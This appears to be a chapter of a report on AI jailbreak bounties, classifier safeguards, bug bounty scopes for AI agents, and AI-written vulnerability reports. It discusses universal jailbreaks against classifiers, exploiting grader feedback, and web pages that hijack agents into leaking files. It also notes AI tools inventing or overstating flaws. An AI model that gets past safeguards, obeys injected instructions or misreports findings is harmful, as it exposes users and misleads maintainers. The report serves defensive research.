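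| Anthropic, ongoing | From 22 May 2025 | $26,000 at first, $35,000 in 2026 | Vetted applicants under NDA | Current classifiers, biological questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April–July 2026 | $25,000, then $50,000 | Vetted applicants under NDA | Five biological questions |
| OpenAI, ongoing | From July 2026 | $50,000 | Vetted applicants under NDA | GPT-5.6 and later models, biological questions |

The top rewards are not directly comparable because Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, while OpenAI's April rules promised $25,000 only to the first person to find one. Under OpenAI's rules, a researcher who came second might have been paid nothing for the same work.

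### Anthropic's private bounty and public challenge

The safeguards in both tests were what Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and for mustard gas (forbidden). A model generates many artificial examples from the list, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the private bounty, one classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway.

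Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants to the private bounty, and 183 took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even when graders required only half as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, though nine answered more than six. When graders required full detail, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, including almost $3,000 for surveys about participants' hours.

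The system that nobody beat refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the private bounty's participants had not attacked it.

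The public challenge came next, and Anthropic reported its results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary with the same title as the paper. The demonstration system had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it, but only 339 got past the first level, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on the system. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline universal jailbreak. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000, although Anthropic had promised only $30,000.

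Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The automated grader's feedback helped them because it showed when an answer was good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question. Anthropic argues that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it. This argument holds for amateurs, but a trained chemist could often judge the answer by reading it.

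The grader refused to mark about 10% of submissions for the fourth question, though Anthropic found that correcting all its errors would have changed only 0.26% of results. The pass marks ranged from 42% of the unrestricted model's average score on one question to 91% on another.

### What later versions changed

Further attacks showed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. An answer in disguised language can look harmless when it is read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the two together. This took more computation, so the team added a lighter first check that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check uses signals that the model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation.

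Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid red-teamers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions in enough detail, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
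| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and clear. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is much weaker, because one high-risk jailbreak is too few to estimate a rate. If the final version were as easy to break as the two-stage system, testers would still find at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time.

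Anthropic has also become faster at repairing its safeguards. In one experiment, it asked models to write variations on known jailbreaks and trained the classifiers on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, although releasing it could take days. But the new classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

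### Why the questions are about biology

A bounty with fixed questions works well for testing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, because detailed instructions for making something like a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. The forbidden material is also narrow, so classifiers can block it without disrupting most users, and Anthropic exempts vetted users who need it for legitimate work.

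Hacking requests are harder to divide into allowed and forbidden, because a company's security staff and an intruder may both ask a model to look for flaws in the same program. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as repairing a known flaw. The groups in between cover tasks like breaking into a network, which is routine security work if the owner agreed to it and a crime otherwise.

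The danger of answering a hacking question also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer would therefore have to keep replacing its list of hacking questions.

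A hacking bounty is still possible. OpenAI wrote a set of malicious hacking requests for AISI's test of GPT-5.5. Testers can also run an attack program in a closed environment to see whether it works, but nobody can safely check a weapon recipe that way.

Anthropic's 2024 announcement offered rewards for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, but all ten questions in the bounty that followed were about CBRN weapons. The results therefore provide very little evidence about safeguards against hacking help. Those safeguards need different criteria for what to block, and they must keep working through long sessions in which the model acts as an agent, whereas Anthropic's bounty tested a chatbot with set questions.

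The closest thing to a cyber bounty is a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 that Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, but that Anthropic doesn't pay for it.

That programme followed an episode described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users until 1 July. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It also asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon researchers' report. According to Fortune (2026), she thought that the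 jailbreak was easy but that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the time. A bounty only for universal jailbreaks would have paid the Amazon researchers nothing for the narrow jailbreak that took the model off the market for almost three weeks. A cyber bounty should probably pay by severity instead, and Anthropic's draft severity scale offers a starting point. It considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

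### What it means when nobody wins

A bounty can go unclaimed because too few people tried. In the public challenge, one of the 339 entrants found a clear universal jailbreak. If people with that ability are equally rare elsewhere, a group of 183 would contain none about 58% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because the two tests used different questions and gave different amounts of feedback, but it suggests the private bounty could easily have missed a jailbreak that existed.

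The pay may also have been too low to keep the best people interested. Excluding the survey fees, Anthropic paid about $92,000 for the private bounty's 4,720 hours, or roughly $20 an hour. Its 2025 safeguards report gives a rate of $520 an hour, based on a $26,000 reward for 50 hours of work, but only a researcher who succeeds earns that. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of success would expect to average $52 an hour, and could probably earn more from ordinary security work.

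A criminal buyer might pay more for a jailbreak than the developer does. Anthropic acknowledges that its bounty would be less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and it hires firms to watch black markets for them. Without a reliable market price, it is hard to say whether a $35,000 bounty is enough. Researchers who prefer public credit may also ignore the bounty and post their jailbreaks online.

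The two-stage system in the table shows that a bounty that finds nothing can be misleading. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside it found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic reports that government testers, also working separately, found a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its safeguards.

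The tests still support the more modest conclusion that Anthropic's classifiers are a real improvement and should stop many amateurs. Before Anthropic introduced them, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, beating them took skilled people at least 33 hours, even with a grader to help. The tests are much weaker evidence about how the classifiers would hold up against a well-funded group that can work for months.

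Testing the participants as well as the model could help a developer interpret a result in which nobody finds a jailbreak. For example, the developer could give participants an older system with a known universal jailbreak, without telling them which system they had. If none of them broke the older system, their failure to break the new one would be weak evidence that the new one was secure.

### Vetting and secrecy

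Anthropic says it limits entry so that it can give participants prompt feedback. The public challenge shows the problem with open entry, since fewer than 3% of entrants passed even one level. Anthropic also screened its 2024 applicants for experience and ethical judgement. This is sensible when the task is to extract information about weapons, but people who pass the screening may attack a system differently from the criminals it has to withstand.

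There is also a good case for keeping a working jailbreak secret until the developer has blocked it, because anyone who read about it before then could use it. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but it expects fixing a more basic weakness to take weeks or months.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that reasoning but object that the secrecy has no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. The developers also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that outsiders cannot see, and they have an interest in announcing that nobody won. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the system well but has a professional stake in changing it.

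Their claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak is too strong, because Anthropic has a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, described in *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. The form is still a weak substitute for a bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic did not explicitly offer money for reports made that way. Other developers handle reports worse. For example, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

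Private grading also makes public disputes hard to settle. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak days after Fable 5's release and that Anthropic denied it was real. Anthropic had not yet published its draft severity scale, so outsiders had no agreed standard for judging the claim.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that NDAs should protect the prompts and the harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They also want exceptions for warning governments and other developers, a published marking scheme, and appeals to an independent expert. The forum post proposes letting people without a track record show their skills in a test environment before joining the real programme.

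A fixed waiting period is important because some jailbreaks may never have a complete fix. Publishing the marking scheme is riskier because participants already exploited the grader without seeing the scheme. The developer might publish the general standard and keep the detailed answer key private. Developers have less reason to withhold how many participants were active, how many hours they worked, how many reports were accepted and rejected, and how long each repair took. Anthropic published much of this for its early tests without revealing a working jailbreak.

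## Bounties and flaw reporting for AI products and agents

Universal jailbreaks are only a small part of what can go wrong with an AI product. The travel company's assistant might show one customer another's bookings, or follow instructions on a hotel's web page. The company may want to pay outsiders who report such flaws, but it can't pay for every bad answer, since any chatbot is sometimes rude or wrong. It needs a scope that specifies which flaws are worth reporting.

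### Deciding what to accept

A company can start assessing a reported flaw by asking who it harms. The company should want to know about any flaw that lets a stranger read a customer's bookings, whatever the cause. It can fairly decline to pay for a report that a user coaxed the assistant into writing an obscene limerick, since only that user sees it. This test fails for dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon, because the people harmed are not users of the product.

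The company should also ask whether it could fix the flaw. It could quickly stop the assistant from sending booking files to outside addresses, but it can't retrain a model it rents from a developer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) recommends that companies in this position either forward reports of model flaws to the developer or disclose which models they use and direct researchers to the developer's policy.

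It helps to define a bounty's scope by results rather than attack names. For example, "any outside content that makes the assistant change a booking without the customer's consent" covers methods that nobody has invented yet. A rule that accepts "prompt injection" but rejects "jailbreaks" can lead to arguments over which one a researcher has found.

### Four findings and where to send them

Suppose a researcher has four findings. A flaw in a sign-in page lets a stranger steal a user's login token, the string of characters a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. An agent reads a hostile web page and sends its user's files to the attacker. A chatbot gives a rude answer. A jailbreak gets a chatbot to give help it is supposed to refuse. The table shows the most likely reporting route for each finding at three companies.

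| Finding | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login token | Security Bug Bounty | General Vulnerability Reward Program | Security bug bounty |
| Agent leaks files | Safety Bug Bounty | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Probably the security bug bounty |
| Rude answer | No reward | No reward; content-reporting channel | No reward |
| Jailbreak | Reward only for universal jailbreaks on biology | No reward; content-reporting channel | Reward only for universal jailbreaks on biology |

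*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, March 2026) announced a bounty for harmful behaviour that may not count as a security flaw. The stolen token belongs in OpenAI's older security programme because it gives a stranger unauthorised access. A researcher who picks the wrong programme loses little, since the two teams can pass reports to each other.

Google's general programme covers almost any web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data, according to a version of its rules published in early 2025. Google opened its AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported top rewards of $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data from flagship and standard products, and $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which the AI programme replaced, already excluded jailbreaks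 and false answers in the user's own session. The newer programme excludes them too, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

Anthropic runs an ordinary security bounty alongside its jailbreak programme. The leaked files probably belong in the security bounty because the attacker takes another person's data. Under its 2025 policy, however, Anthropic also invited reports of any safety concern about Claude, so a researcher could reasonably ask Anthropic first. The HackerOne programme for Fable 5 accepts other jailbreaks but does not pay for them.

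Microsoft grades AI flaws with a separate severity table. By August 2025 it had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues followed, mostly to adjust the grading and the bounty amounts. A researcher with the file-leaking agent should therefore find the matching entry in the current table and describe the flaw in its terms. Microsoft, like other vendors, treats the stolen token as an ordinary security flaw. The rude answer is unlikely to earn anything, and the researcher should check the current rules before working on a jailbreak.

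### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and its 50% rule

The programme's first category is for attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It covers OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products. Other categories include agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, answers in which a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. OpenAI may also pay for unlisted flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

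A hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time. This rule screens out flukes and reduces the number of tests needed to check a repair. If an attack works only one time in 40, engineers need to see it fail about 120 times in a row to trust a repair, compared with five times for an attack that works half the time. They may also need dozens of attempts to reproduce the rarer attack once.

However, the rule also excludes some dangerous attacks. Suppose a hostile web page hijacks one in ten agents that read it. Its 10% success rate is far below the 50% threshold, but if 10,000 agents visit the page, about 1,000 users lose their files. Failed attempts matter little to the attacker because each new visitor provides another try with no extra work.

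OpenAI's threshold applies to the finished attack, not to the failed attempts before it, so it is less strict than the low success rates in Gray Swan's contest suggest. At least half of the contest's successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again, so many attacks that researchers would bother to report may meet the threshold.

The number of test runs matters when an attack's true success rate is near the threshold, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many are required. With ten runs, an attack with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and appearing to qualify. An attack with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of appearing to fail. With 100 runs, both errors fall below 3%. A company that copies the rule should state how many runs it wants and ask for a log of every run, including failures.

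*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, published in June 2026, argues that the 50% threshold is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. This example is weak, since the programme excludes jailbreaks and OpenAI's announcement applies the threshold only to hijacking and data theft. The hostile web page is a better argument for the same conclusion.

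The post also quotes a more lenient rule from the programme's terms: OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher proves they aren't a fluke. An attack that empties a mailbox one time in five is therefore still worth reporting. A clearer rule would require less reliability as the harm and the number of people an attacker could reach increase.

### Few awards and small payments

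According to the June post, the programme had rewarded only six reports since it began in July 2025. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $7,500 for serious flaws that researchers can reproduce consistently and for which they suggest a fix.

The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. The alternatives are that too few researchers knew about the programme or that OpenAI interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepts and rejects.

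Six awards are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the three-month average may come from one or two payments. OpenAI also didn't announce the programme to the public until March 2026, eight months after the start date in the post. If few people could take part before then, a small number of awards is to be expected.

The post's most useful suggestion is that OpenAI publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons and the amounts paid. This would save researchers from working on flaws that don't qualify and let outsiders judge whether OpenAI pays fairly. OpenAI could leave out details that would let someone repeat an attack.

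### A flaw that crossed two companies

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to keep testing within a written scope. The security firm Hacktron found a way to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in to OpenAI's help forum. Another company, Discourse, supplied the forum's software and hosted it. Hacktron first used a flaw in an image-processing component to take control of the forum's server, then used a separate flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system to get from the forum into ChatGPT accounts.

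rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, give a timeline. They broke into the forum early on 25 July and reported it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd a few hours later. They then used an OpenAI employee's account to propose a harmless change to the company's internal code, which proved how far the access went without their reading anything sensitive. They added this to the report and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission.

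They also reported the forum flaw to Discourse that day, through HackerOne. Discourse had a fix ready two days later and published a warning the day after that. OpenAI closed the report on 1 September with a reward of $6,500, and Hacktron published its account on 13 September.

When it made the award, OpenAI said its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing on the forum, so it was paying for the flaw in its own sign-in system and not for the break-in at Discourse. The exclusion is defensible because OpenAI can't give permission to attack another company's server. But real attackers would have ignored it, and without the break-in, Hacktron could not have shown that the sign-in flaw exposed OpenAI's internal code.

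A researcher in this position would do better to report the sign-in weakness first and ask both companies for permission to go further. The owner can help by offering a test copy of any outside service that connects to its accounts, so that researchers could show the full damage without touching someone else's system.

### OpenAI's changes in November 2026

In November, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The base reward for an exceptional critical flaw can still reach $100,000, and bonuses can raise the total to $172,000.

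OpenAI pays one bonus for the quality of the report. It wants a reliable demonstration that isolates the flaw and shows when an attacker could use it, since this helps engineers write the fix. A five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses at higher tiers, and short campaigns will offer extra money to researchers who test new features. The campaigns seem well aimed, because outsiders have had the least time to examine those features. The loyalty scheme should keep experienced researchers coming back, but a newcomer may earn less than a regular for the same flaw.

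OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. Hacktron's award was about two months old, so it fell outside that window.

The increases apply to the security programme, so it now matters more which of OpenAI's two programmes a report falls under. The top base reward for a security flaw is more than 13 times the $7,500 maximum that SecurityWeek reported for safety flaws in March. An agent that hands over a user's mailbox may do as much damage as a stolen login token, but a researcher who reports it could earn far less if OpenAI's staff class the flaw as a safety problem. Researchers now have good reason to look for a conventional flaw behind every hijacked agent and to argue that their report belongs in the security programme.

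OpenAI is also paying for tests by invitation. More than 250 people used its models to find and fix flaws across the company in an earlier internal security sprint, a short period of concentrated testing, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would join its staff in the next sprint and use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences.

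Four days later OpenAI announced work with Hacktron. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026), the firm will test whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they connect to outside services, which is where Hacktron had broken in that summer. An invited firm can agree on a test in advance with everyone whose systems it will touch, and so examine connections that a public bounty has to exclude. A separate OpenAI partner programme gives approved security firms access to its models for cybersecurity work. The firms keep control of the models, and their customers get no direct access.

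### What most vendors exclude

Piao and colleagues studied how AI vendors handle flaw reports. They took 264 vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, each vendor's website and the standard file that many sites use to publish security contacts. They found policies for 168 vendors and no reporting channel for the other 96 (36%).

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The team sorted 422 passages from these vendors' policies by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025. The next table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

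| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The types overlap and one vendor may appear in several rows, so adding up the rows wouldn't give the number of vendors that exclude model behaviour. The rows still show clearly enough that vendors accept flaws that break a familiar security rule, but are much more divided about whether to accept flaws in what the model writes. A researcher who has used prompt injection to read someone else's files should therefore put the unauthorized file access in the report's title and the technique in the explanation.

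Seven vendors rejected AI reports. Another 115 had policies or security contacts that didn't address AI flaws, but that doesn't always mean they refuse such reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. The study is also somewhat out of date. In 2025 the researchers listed OpenAI among the vendors that sent AI problems to a separate channel without a reward, but OpenAI started paying publicly for reports of agent hijacking the following March.

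### The reasons vendors give

The most common reason for excluding AI flaws, which eight vendors gave, is that the report shows too little harm. Google, for example, argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a good reason not to pay for jailbreaks that only produce rude answers, but it doesn't hold when the user could use a dangerous answer against other people.

Seven vendors said the supposed flaw was intended behavior. The study's title comes from a Google policy that makes this argument about abuse. A model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a scam, and no patch would remove only the second ability. Even so, a sudden rise in such reports could show that a filter has stopped working. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a separate reporting channel, whether or not they pay for the reports.

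Five vendors objected that AI flaws are hard to reproduce. Reporting the success rate and number of runs would address much of this objection. Four accepted the risk because they thought it was low. GitHub, for instance, called it a trade-off between security and usability.

Two vendors said they couldn't patch the flaws. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit bounties well because nobody can fix them one at a time. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is a partial answer, because the company used the results to improve its classifiers without fixing the model itself. But this approach requires staff who can retrain a classifier, and the travel company has none.

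These exclusions leave a gap between what vendors accept and what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The true gap is probably smaller, because the database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours public embarrassments over break-ins that few people notice. Bounties also shouldn't necessarily cover all of these problems. Misinformation, for example, often has no single fault that an outsider could find and an engineer could fix.

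### Reporting a flaw when no bounty fits

Researchers also need somewhere to report flaws that don't qualify for a reward. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms also vary widely. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems they compared allow anonymous reports.

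FLARE-AI is designed to replace several reporting forms with one. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw or incident in any company's AI system. The researcher first answers a few questions to classify the problem, and the form then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are compulsory. The researcher can then download the report and handle it alone, or send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once, in a format their software can read.

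Longpre and colleagues designed the flaw report form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the experts tested it by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. People who report flaws wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail, so the opening questions are a compromise.

The form can deliver a report, but it can't make recipients act on it or pay for it. Sending a working attack to many organisations gives it more chances to leak. A researcher could reduce that risk by sending the full attack only to the affected developers and a general description to public databases. Anyone who found the flaw in a private bounty should check the agreement first, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's non-disclosure terms may forbid sharing it at all.

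In many countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime, even for someone who only wants to report them. So a researcher who gets a model to produce such an image shouldn't save it or attach it to a report. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this, and FLARE-AI includes some.

When several companies share a flaw, a common name for it helps them avoid duplicating work. In ordinary software, that name is a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws. OpenAI (2025) commits in its *CVE assignment policy* to assigning numbers to security flaws that outsiders find in its products. The policy covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems and data, so the stolen login token could qualify, but a rude answer would not.

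Researchers also need a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection if they follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. A company can offer a safe harbour without paying for reports, as OpenAI did in 2024 for research into its models' behaviour. The travel company could do the same for jailbreaks of its assistant. It should also state whether it will restore accounts that its automatic systems ban during permitted testing, since a promise not to sue doesn't cover that.

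A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. OpenAI's promise could not have protected Hacktron from a complaint by Discourse, and a single test of an agent that reads mail, books hotels and makes payments may involve several companies' systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed that AI developers adopt broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, along with standard reports and a shared way to distribute them. FLARE-AI provides much of the reporting infrastructure, but each company still decides whether to offer legal protection.

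The law also requires companies to report some flaws themselves. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makers of software and connected devices must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and provide more detail within 72 hours. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for these duties. They don't apply to a flaw that only a researcher has exploited. A researcher who finds signs that attackers have already exploited a flaw should say so at the top of the report, because the company may have only a day to warn the authorities.

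## Sorting vulnerability reports when AI helps write them

Every reporting channel depends on someone checking the reports. Writing a convincing report used to take hours or days, which discouraged most people from sending worthless ones. A language model can now write a convincing report in minutes, but checking it takes about as long as before. *Agents vs. agents*, from the search and security software company Elastic, estimates that a typical report takes up 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time.

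Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for a valid flaw and a model's guesses are right one time in a hundred. Each guess is then worth $10 on average to the sender. Few people would spend a day writing a report for $10, but many would spend two minutes. For every $1,000 it pays out, the owner also has to check 99 worthless reports, which takes about 74 hours at 45 minutes each.

Triagers also can no longer take a well-written report as a sign of careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that almost anyone can now produce one, so the hard part is finding out whether its claims are true.

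Reports that take little effort to write cause three problems. Some describe flaws that don't exist, and the owner can deal with those by demanding proof. Others describe real flaws that would almost never hurt anyone, so the owner needs a stricter definition of a vulnerability. The rest describe real and serious flaws, but they arrive faster than anyone can fix the flaws. Filtering out these reports would be a mistake, and the owner needs more staff or a better way to decide what to fix first.

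### AI hunters on the leaderboards

A vulnerability report made with AI can still be good. In 2025 XBOW, an AI penetration-testing tool, became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits its success to checking findings with fixed tests instead of a language model. Because a model can easily invent a flaw, a test might put a random string in a file that outsiders shouldn't be able to read. It would accept a finding only if the agent returns the string, which the agent is very unlikely to guess.

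Autonomous hunters submitted 560 valid reports and had a validity rate of 49%, according to HackerOne's 2025 research, cited in Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). They did best on surface-level flaws. Their validity rate compares well with the platform's overall record, since 60–80% of all submissions are invalid, according to HackerOne's *Hai Triage*.

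They don't need a large budget either. The security firm FireCompass (2026) ran an agent on HackerOne from April to July, spending about $5,000 a month on computing, and reported that it ranked third on a US leaderboard. The firm picked the date and the leaderboard filters, so the result shows only that a cheap agent can compete for a while.

### What happened at curl

The open-source project curl, a tool and code library for transferring data, has had all three problems within two years. A small team maintains the software, which has perhaps 30 billion installations. The project opened a bounty in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains the bounty's closure in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He writes that more than 15% of reports used to be confirmed vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many reports described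 flaws that AI had made up, and some reporters put more effort into arguing that a flaw was critical than into helping to fix it.

Stenberg had tried milder remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

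The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted false reports. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar surge at Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties.

Reports then dropped sharply, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so the cause is unclear. In March it returned to HackerOne without rewards. Reports rose again to more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, but most were now accurate. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI models also improved during those months.

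By summer the maintainers were exhausted, and they refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while and that he knew of no harm from it. But a pause doesn't stop attackers, and the maintainers still had the work to do in August.

In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner for open-source code found one of curl's worst flaws in years. A malicious server could have used it to run code on a victim's computer, though only under unlikely conditions. The curl team released its next version two weeks early, fixing the flaw and 21 other vulnerabilities.

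In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from the same scanner in one email. The maintainers confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so most of the reports identified real bugs but overstated their importance. Three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor, but curl would then risk missing another flaw like September's.

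### Whether the share of valid reports rose or fell

The share of valid reports rose in 2026 in most of the places that measured it, but from a low starting point. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering 120,918 bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) relays figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue, and *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) gives HackerOne's own account.

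| Where | What changed |
|---|---|
| curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities rose from below 5% of reports in 2025 to about 16% by April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Reports with nothing to fix fell from a peak of 42% to 24% by October 2026 |
| 101 open-source projects | Valid share of AI-involved reports rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter |
| HackerOne | Signal-to-noise ratio was improving by November 2026 (no figure given) |
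| Elastic | Signal-to-noise ratio fell in the first half of 2026 |

These measures aren't equivalent. The share for curl excludes reports of ordinary bugs, which made up about another 43% of its reports earlier in 2026, so over half of the reports were about something worth fixing. Liu and colleagues counted only reports that maintainers had ruled on, and most bug reports have nothing to do with security. They also found AI involvement in 8.3% of reports in the third quarter of 2026, compared with Stenberg's 100%, so they probably missed a lot of undisclosed use.

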